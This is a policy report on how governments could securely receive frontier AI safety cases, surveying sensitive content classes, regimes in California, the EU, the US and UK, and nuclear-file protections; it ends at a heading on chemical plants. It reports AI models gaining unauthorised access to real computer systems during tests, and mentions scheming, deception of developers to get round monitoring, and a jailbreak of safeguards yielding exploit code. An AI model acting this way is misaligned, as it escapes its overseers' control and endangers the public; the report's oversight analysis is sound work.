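# How a government body could receive frontier AI safety cases securely

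## What is a safety case, and which parts of it are sensitive?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting, together with the supporting evidence. Companies in the nuclear, rail, aviation and petrochemical industries have written safety cases for decades, often to persuade a regulator or their own board to approve a system for use. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have taken an interest in using safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that trains the model (the developer) would write the case and send it to a public body (the receiving body) with annexes, evidence and later updates. Together, these documents make up the submission. Some of the submission would be valuable to a rival company, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, so a government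 that asks for one also has to decide what kind of body can be trusted to hold it.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases began in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) connects their spread to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly demonstrated that their plants were safe by showing that they had followed set design rules. Critics objected that this gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the plant as a whole. The reviewer of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince the reviewer that it is safe.

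The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body that tests frontier models and sits inside the UK science department. Its *Safety cases at AISI* uses the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Nobody can judge from an argument's conclusions alone whether it has these qualities.

### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrate each part with a sketch for an imaginary AI model. The sketch is meant only to show the form of a safety case, and they do not claim that a real case built on it would be sound.

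The scope defines which system the case covers and under what conditions. In the sketch, the system is a neural network with one trillion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The developer has pre-trained it on web text using 10²⁶ computing operations, tuned it with human feedback, and made it available online to anyone with a free account. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected usage policy violations to a member of staff. The scope also limits how long the case holds. The developer allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), and for additional training using over 10% of the original computation. Once the model passes those margins, the developer must prepare a new case.

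The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, the developer has to show that the probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million (10⁻⁷) a year. Regulators in other industries often set two limits and require the operator to make any risk between them as low as reasonably practicable. A limit of 10⁻⁷ is too low to measure directly. If a system runs for *T* years without a disaster, the usual statistical upper bound on the yearly rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*T*, so confirming the limit would take about 30 million years without a disaster. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on the argument. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to use stand-ins for risk, such as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill that the model must not reach.

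The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives through a hierarchy of claims. The sketch uses an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer breaks this claim down into red lines for dangerous capabilities and argues that the model crosses none of them. For stronger models, a developer would instead have to argue that control measures prevent the harm, that the model reliably refrains from causing it, or that other AI systems have verified that it will refrain.

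As evidence, the imaginary developer attaches a report on how it identified the risks and a record naming the experts who helped set the red lines. It also attaches the results of its capability tests and the test script, a report by external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults), and a forecast of how later enhancements could raise the model's capabilities.

How sensitive a safety case is depends largely on which argument it makes. An inability argument rests mainly on test scores, many of which developers already publish. Once a model has the dangerous skill, the developer must argue from its safeguards, and a reviewer cannot assess a safeguard without knowing how it works. In cybersecurity, the inability argument is already hard to sustain. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model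 the company had released. A year earlier, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) described the models of the time as able to do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

### Frameworks, model cards and incident reports

Developers already publish a good deal about safety, and some of it, such as their safety frameworks, resembles a safety case. A safety framework is a company-wide policy. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, developers use these policies to commit to testing for dangerous capabilities, securing and restricting models that approach a threshold, and halting development if their measures prove insufficient. A safety case, by contrast, concerns one system. A developer can build it on the framework, but Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer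 must then also justify the framework, by explaining why a model that stays below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

A model card, or system card, describes one model and reports its test results. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, for instance, covers risks from misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Buhl and colleagues think such cards arguably already contain inability arguments, though readers have to piece them together.

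Incident reports describe events that have already happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revisits three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An incident can still undermine a safety case by providing evidence against one of its claims. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incident disclosures.

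Most of what developers published in 2025 and 2026 falls well short of a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. By the following summer, five large developers had issued fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds and independent audits.

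Google DeepMind came much closer in 2025 with an explicit safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the document. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised its clear structure but found serious gaps. The company had not defined severe harm, and the reviewers could not establish whether anyone had used the case in deciding to deploy the model. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

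Anthropic took a similar step in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the misalignment risk of the company's deployed models. Anthropic released it with an internal review and one by METR. Bowman said the 60-page report, which covers nine representative pathways to catastrophe, took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The August 2026 successor bases its argument about misalignment on numbered claims, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) describes the parts on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons as less formal.

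These are reports to the public. Companies that build products on frontier models do not get safety cases for them, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Researchers at UK AISI say that nobody can yet write "full and correct" safety cases for frontier AI, and *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) lists the open problems. Some safety engineers also object that AI developers start the work too late, at deployment instead of at design. A body set up now to receive safety cases would therefore receive early and uneven documents.

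### Sorting one safety case

Suppose a developer submits a safety case for a hypothetical model, Heron, which can find and exploit software flaws and guide laboratory work in biology. Because the developer cannot argue that Heron lacks dangerous capabilities, it argues that filters block dangerous requests, staff monitor accounts for misuse, and only vetted customers can use the model with the filters off.

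Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four grounds on which the company may cut text from its public risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Legal obligations, such as export controls or a contract with a third party, can apply to almost any page. The other three grounds correspond fairly well to classes of material in Heron's file. Anthropic sets no time limits for these grounds, but the classes stay sensitive for very different lengths of time. The periods below are rough judgements based on how quickly each kind of information ages.

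| Contents of Heron's file | Who is harmed by disclosure | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Public:** intended uses, risk limit, main claims, summary scores | Nobody, beyond some embarrassment for the developer | Not sensitive after release |
| **Commercial secrets:** model size, architecture, training data and methods, costs | The developer and its partners | Until rivals catch up, perhaps one or two model generations |
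| **Unfixed weaknesses:** known ways around the filters, gaps in monitoring | People whom a misuser could then harm | Until the repair, and longer if other models share the fault |
| **Hazardous test results:** working attacks on software, detailed biological guidance | Users of the software; the public at large | Until users have installed a fix; for biology, indefinitely |
| **Details of safeguards:** what the filters catch, what triggers a human check | The public, and the developer that must rebuild them | While the safeguard or a close successor is in service |
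| **Personal data:** named experts and testers, staff, users' conversations | The people concerned | For years, often for life |

The public class is larger than one might expect. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names the cyber tests it ran, compares the model with earlier ones, and gives an overall risk rating, so Heron's developer would struggle to justify keeping the same kind of information secret. The developer may prefer to keep a poor score secret because it is embarrassing, but embarrassment gives the receiving body no reason to agree.

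Parts of a safety case that look harmless can contain commercial secrets. The scope in the 2024 sketch begins with the number of parameters and the amount of computation, which are close to the details Anthropic forbids its external reviewers to disclose ("model architecture, cost, or size"). Such facts may be trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Their value falls as rivals advance, but if they are published even once, the receiving body cannot make them secret again.

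The material that would help an attacker needs finer sorting, because some of it stays dangerous much longer than the rest. Suppose testers have found a way past Heron's biology filter and the repair is three weeks off. Until the repair, the paragraph that describes the method is among the most dangerous in the file. Afterwards, the developer might publish it as a warning to others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a real example, an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards that Anthropic made public in August 2026. Publication then brought the company some bad press, but a file that recorded the gap while it was still open could have led a hostile reader to it. Some weaknesses have no clean repair, however, and descriptions of those may stay dangerous indefinitely.

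Test results are sensitive mainly in their detail. A score on a biology test can be public, but the transcript behind it cannot, because correct laboratory guidance does not go out of date. In a cyber test, Heron may have found a real flaw in widely used software, and that software's users would be at risk if the details leaked. The test questions also need protection. If they leak, they may end up in the training data of later models, and reviewers, including those at the receiving body, could then learn very little from the scores.

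Details of safeguards stay sensitive for longer than details of a single weakness, because developers reuse safeguards from one model to the next. Someone who knows how many suspicious requests trigger a human check can stay just under that number. In the public risk report for its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had cut some text because publishing it would increase the risk of misuse, and other text because it was commercially sensitive or proprietary and the public benefit did not justify revealing it. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report lists one appendix only as redacted, without its title.

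The file would also contain a lot of personal data, which gets less attention. The evidence in the 2024 sketch includes the names of the experts who helped set the red lines. Heron's file might also name the red-teamers and the employees with access to the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are themselves worth stealing), and include conversations from accounts that the monitors flagged. A foreign intelligence service could use this information to choose whom to recruit or threaten, even long after Heron had been retired.

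A single page often belongs to several classes. One paragraph of a red-team report may name the tester, describe the filter and quote the dangerous answer. The receiving body would therefore have to classify each passage separately and set a review date for many of them. The argument also makes the whole file more sensitive than its parts. It connects each safeguard to the harm it is supposed to prevent and, if the developer is candid, includes the remaining doubts, so an attacker who had the whole file would know where to begin.

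### The reviewer's need and the developer's fear

The parts of a safety case that a thief would most want are largely the parts a reviewer most needs. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask for a model of the system and its surroundings, the developer's analysis of how harm could arise, and the developer's own view of which parts of the case are weakest. In the DeepMind case, they had little beyond the published paper. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or what oversight applied to which use. Where a developer has good reason to withhold evidence, they want it to say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, let trusted reviewers see it under controlled access.

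METR has had this kind of access. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, to assess one of Anthropic's reports, METR used a version with five passages withheld from the public, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where the report notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Developers can evidently share more privately than they publish, and the public can still learn whether the missing parts mattered.

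It is less certain that developers would be as open with a government office. They would plausibly include less detail if they expected the office to release their documents, fail to protect them from theft, or let others use them against the company. A law can require a safety case, but the developer still decides how frankly to describe its doubts, and a reviewer may not notice what the developer has left out.

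The most direct evidence is a footnote in Anthropic's policy, which says external reviewers will receive nearly complete reports. The company may withhold a passage if sharing it would endanger its legal right to treat the information as confidential, though it expects to do this rarely. It says it would not cut material merely because it is sensitive, or to lower the risk of a leak. Under this stated policy, weak legal protection would make a submission less complete, but fear of theft would not. However, Anthropic chooses these reviewers and binds them to secrecy, and a developer might feel differently about a public office it had not chosen.

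Developers also have some reason to fear that what they disclose will be used against them. After Anthropic answered questions from Congress about its 2026 security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar replied that the company's disclosures were "troubling on its own terms", and used the company's own account to point out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. Such a response gives developers an incentive to say less, although it does not show that Anthropic did so afterwards. Holding a company to its own admissions is a large part of what oversight is for, so a receiving body could reasonably promise protection against theft and against rivals, but not that candour will never have consequences. Barrett and colleagues similarly worried that publishing their criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases in future, though they report no instance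 of this.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says he was sceptical of such reports but changed his mind after reading the August 2026 one, because the company had published alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. He qualifies his praise with "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which an outside reader cannot check.

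Documents can also lack detail for reasons other than fear of disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* says low scores may be natural in such a young field, and Barrett and colleagues attribute the gaps in DeepMind's case to the state of the field more than to the company. They did not find the hazard analyses that usually support a safety case in the published material, and they could not tell whether DeepMind had withheld them or never written them. Better protection would lead developers to share analyses they were withholding, but it would not produce missing ones. It would also make it harder for a developer to cite the risk of disclosure as the reason for a gap, so a reviewer could press the developer on whether anyone had done the work.

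## What do governments receive from AI developers today?

No government requires developers to hand over full safety cases for frontier models. The European Union comes closest, because developers that follow its code of practice send it a report on each of their most capable models before selling the model there. California gets short summaries and incident reports. The US federal government and the United Kingdom mostly get access to the models, under agreements that developers can legally decline. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless forced one developer to take two models offline. The dispute that followed centered on how weak a model's safeguards can be before it is no longer safe enough to deploy, which a safety case should settle in advance.

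### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports and assess catastrophic risks, and violations carry civil penalties. Much of this material is public, but the confidential part goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. Large developers send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it.

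Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing, the developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Cal OES quotes the sentence that creates this duty on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The sentence sets no length, format or list of contents for the summaries. An analysis by the California State Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Internal use means that a company's own staff and systems work with a model, often before anyone outside can. The public learns little about this stage, so the summaries cover something that a system card published at release may not.

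Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, uses it in-house for six months before release. Cal OES might receive two one-page summaries stating that the company has assessed the risk and considers it low. These would contain the conclusion of a safety case without the argument or the evidence. SB 53 gives Cal OES some reason to trust these summaries, because it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes. But someone would need to see the underlying assessment to prove that a summary was misleading.

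Incident reports are similarly brief. Under the governing section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of Cal OES. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and it must say whether the incident involved internal use. The developer can amend it later.

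The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and Mayer Brown list the cases:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
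- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under that wording, a company might not have to report a model that broke into strangers' computers, as Anthropic's models did during tests in 2026, if nobody was hurt, the damage was well short of catastrophic and the model had not deceived its developer. A receiving body that relied on this channel could therefore miss events that are direct evidence of whether a developer's controls work.

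Cal OES takes both kinds of report through one secure portal on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's website, where the public can also report incidents. The office must review what developers report and may review what the public reports. It can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from January 2027 it must publish an annual summary without company names. It must limit access to the internal-use reports to staff with a need to know. Developers are legally required to file, but they largely decide how much to include, and the section gives the office no power to demand the assessment behind a summary or to delay a model.

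*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to verify their claims. Its contributors include one person who now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic. Government still has limited means to verify what it receives through the confidential channel. The report says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. It also notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so the law's choice of short reports over full arguments is spreading.

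### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act states these duties in general terms, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that offers one way to meet them. According to the Commission, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 of the Act, which applies to all providers, and its chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55, which applies only to the most advanced models. Companies can decline to sign the Code, but they must then comply with the Act and show that they do in some other way.

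The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission raises or refines it. If it does neither, the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, could receive many more reports than its staff can read closely.

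A signatory first sends the AI Office its safety framework. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. The framework must define tiers of risk, describe the protections each tier requires, and state which risks the company will accept and why. It must also estimate when the company will reach a higher tier than it has so far, and explain whether outsiders, including governments, have a say in the company's decisions.

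The developer then assesses the particular model. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable under its framework. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the assessment. It must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on this process before the model goes on the market, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the report should document in detail how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks, and that the developer must update it as the risks evolve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the same process applies before a significant update to an existing model.

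Together, the framework and the Model Report cover most of what Buhl and colleagues include in a safety case. The framework sets the objectives by defining acceptable risk and justifying that definition. The report provides analysis and evidence about a named model. A developer could write the report as a full safety case, one part of which might look roughly like DeepMind's scheming case, or it could send something looser. The Code ties the level of detail to the level of risk, which leaves open how much detail is enough.

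Because the report to Brussels is due only by the time the model goes on the market, Heron's developer could run the model internally for months before submitting it. California's summaries cover this period. The Code expects lighter tests throughout development, but it requires the full assessment only before the model goes on the market and when certain later conditions arise.

Under the Code's transparency chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), developers also keep technical documentation on each model up to date and give it to the AI Office on request, sometimes because a national authority has asked for it. They must also report serious incidents. According to BCLP, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's deadline is 15 days.

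SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reported in July 2025 that the AI Office would be able to enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for those already on the market. The start date for new models was 2 August 2026. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that wants to sell in Europe therefore cannot refuse these demands outright, though it can try to provide as little as the AI Office will accept.

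Before those powers began, the Commission had to negotiate for access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, whose hacking ability had worried officials in Brussels since April. The Commission evidently thought a written report was not enough and wanted to examine the model too.

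### The US federal government

Congress has passed no law requiring developers to submit safety documents for frontier models. The main channel is a set of voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI. The center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, bringing the total to five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

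Under these agreements, developers mainly provide models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement by CAISSI's parent agency, says that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure the worst a model could do. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's own remit is to lead unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

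Under this arrangement, the government produces its own evidence, so it depends less on the developer's frankness than it does with written submissions. But a test covers only what a tester can try. With access to Heron, CAISSI could measure how well the model exploits software flaws and whether its filters can be bypassed. It could not learn from the model whether the developer's staff act on alerts, how carefully they vet customers, or what they do with Heron internally. A safety case for Heron would depend heavily on all of these.

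On 2 June 2026 President Trump added a second channel with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, give it access to the model, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

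Under the order, this access begins up to 30 days before a model's release to the other trusted partners, not before its public release as news reports often say, so the government may see a model well before the public does. The order is also narrower than its title suggests, because only cyber capabilities determine whether a model is covered. Heron's skill in biology would not count. The order mentions no safety case or other written argument, and it rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

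*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework by their August deadline. The White House has kept the text secret, so outsiders do not know whether it includes requests for documents as well as access. At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a plan built on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball sees as a continuation of self-regulation.

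### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

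Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government has not published its reasoning.

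Anthropic and the US government disagreed about what the finding meant. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to such bypasses was probably impossible. It had aimed to make them either narrow, so that each unlocked little, or very hard to find, and to catch the rest through monitoring. A narrow bypass that yielded routine defensive work was consistent with that argument, though a universal one that opened up a wide range of attacks would have refuted it. The government evidently judged the narrow bypass serious enough to justify withdrawing the model. With a safety case, officials could have checked the Amazon report against Anthropic's claims, and both sides might have agreed before launch on what sort of finding would reopen the decision. Early access to the model had not settled this, even though, by Anthropic's account, the government had helped to test Fable's safeguards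 in the weeks before release.

On 26 June Commerce relaxed the order to let listed organisations use Mythos again, including their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the department's letter as saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these users. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls entirely, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests.

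The department attached conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the accompanying safeguards. It also promised to notify them of significant bypasses and to share its reports on misuse with them before publishing them. The government will receive some of the evidence that a safety case would contain, but not an argument that connects it.

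The order's legal basis is doubtful. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls this the first time the government has enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even on American soil (a "deemed export"). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this rule fits a chatbot poorly, because a user has only potential access to answers that do not exist yet, and the bureau that runs export controls has said that potential access is not a release. Commerce could in principle have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. A court might have rejected the order, but Anthropic complied within hours, so the order took effect in practice whether or not it was lawful.

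The agreements and the executive order are legally voluntary, but a developer can no longer assume that it can decline without consequences. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that such steps amount to licensing in practice. The think tank is a determined critic of the administration, and OpenAI described a request, not an order. Still, a company that had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight would be reluctant to refuse.

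### The United Kingdom

UK AISI has studied safety cases more closely than perhaps any other public body, but it has no legal right to receive one. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter remarked, while praising UK AISI's hiring, that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". UK AISI works with developers by agreement, so a developer could withhold a model or a document without breaking any law.

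UK AISI mainly receives access for testing. Anthropic lists it, the US government and several private groups among the organisations that attacked Fable's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. This is deeper access than a copy of the finished model, since testers can look for gaps while the developer can still close them. UK AISI can tell the developer what it finds, but it cannot make the developer wait for a repair or postpone a release.

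Britain's access to American models also depends on the US government. The US order of 12 June covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so its wording would include British officials testing the models in London. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, British testers could lose early access to American models even if the companies were willing to provide it.

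### Duties and powers compared

Only the EU's Model Report could amount to a full safety case, if the developer chooses to write it as one. California receives summaries and short reports, while the American and British testing bodies receive model access and any other material the developer chooses to provide. The bodies that receive information are not always the ones with the power to act. In the United States, the department that could shut down a model had no right to demand an argument for its safety, and the state office that receives documents has no power to stop a model.

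| | Duty | Content | Timing | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Binding under SB 53; the developer largely decides the detail | Summaries of assessments of internal use; four-item incident reports | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Civil penalties for violations; Cal OES cannot block a model |
| **European Union** | Binding under the AI Act; the Code is one voluntary way to comply | Safety framework and Model Report, potentially a full safety case; technical documentation on request | Before a model goes on the market, with later updates; the most urgent incidents within 2 to 5 days | Demands for information, evaluations, fines, restriction or recall; since August 2026 for new models |
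| **US federal** | Voluntary in law, under pressure in practice | Model access, often with safeguards reduced; no known duty to submit a safety case | Before release; under the June order, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | CAISSI has none; Commerce has used export controls, on disputed legal grounds |
| **United Kingdom** | Voluntary | Access to models and safeguards for testing | By agreement, in Fable's case in the weeks before launch | None |

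## How do regulators in other industries protect secret safety files?

Regulators in other industries have held sensitive files for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds plans that show where a reactor site's alarms are and how soon armed help would arrive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds manufacturing methods that competitors would like to copy. The American rules for nuclear, chemical, infrastructure and drug files differ on whether officials who read a confidential file may also use it against the company that wrote it, which matters to any developer.

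### Nuclear security plans

In 1980 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to protect "safeguards information", which means the detailed security measures for nuclear material and for equipment vital to a plant's safety. This information is not classified, but according to an NRC text in the Federal Register (2005), holders protect it more like classified material than like private or proprietary data.

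eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the detailed rules. The rules protect alarm layouts, patrol routes, lock combinations, the size and weapons of the response force, the description of the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat, and passages in inspection reports that reveal uncorrected weaknesses. Protection for shipment schedules ends ten days after the last shipment in a series. Once a plant has corrected a weakness, the decision to disclose it depends partly on how disclosure would affect plants with similar systems. A body receiving AI safety cases would need much the same test when deciding whether to disclose a repaired bypass of the filters on the hypothetical model Heron.

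A reader of any rank must have a need to know, meaning that their task requires the document. They must also pass an FBI criminal records check and a background check for trustworthiness, though some officials are exempt because of their jobs. Every page carries a conspicuous marking at the top and bottom. The first page also names the person who decided that the document qualified, gives the date, and warns of civil and criminal sanctions.

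The handling rules are specific. Staff must keep unattended documents in a locked container that doesn't show what is inside. They may process the information on a stand-alone computer, which has no connection to any network that unauthorised people can reach. Unless that computer is in a locked container, it must start from a removable drive, which staff lock away after use. Posted documents go in two sealed envelopes, with the marking only on the inner one. Staff may email a file if they encrypt it by an approved method. They must also check that a photocopier's memory or network connection won't give anyone else a copy.

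Under the general requirements in the eCFR, these duties bind anyone who receives the information, and the NRC can add to them by order. NRC's *Order Imposing Safeguards Information Protection Requirements for Access to Safeguards Information* (2026) applied them to Blue Energy, which had sent only a letter of intent to apply for a construction permit. A law on AI safety cases could bind outside reviewers and contractors in the same way, without needing a separate promise from each one.

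Under the U.S. Code, the NRC can impose civil penalties on anyone who breaks these rules, whether or not they hold a licence. The maximum in 2026 is $372,240 per violation per day, according to the NRC (2026). Wilful violation is also a crime under the U.S. Code, punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to twenty if the offender intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

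The NRC can still use a security plan against the company that submitted it. The plan is part of the basis for the licence, and the NRC can change, suspend or revoke the licence if the plant falls short. Congress did limit the secrecy. The NRC must apply the minimum restrictions needed and justify each new rule in a report to Congress. Courts can review its decisions, and it cannot use the law to withhold information from the responsible congressional committees.

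Opponents of a nuclear plant can sometimes see its protected files. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out how people who wanted to contest licence changes at the Crane Clean Energy Center, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, could apply for access to safeguards information. The official presiding over the hearing can settle disputes about whether an applicant has a need to know.

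Some of these details may soon change. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to replace prescriptive security rules with performance-based ones, and the proposal covers the handling of safeguards information.

### Chemical plants and the law that expired

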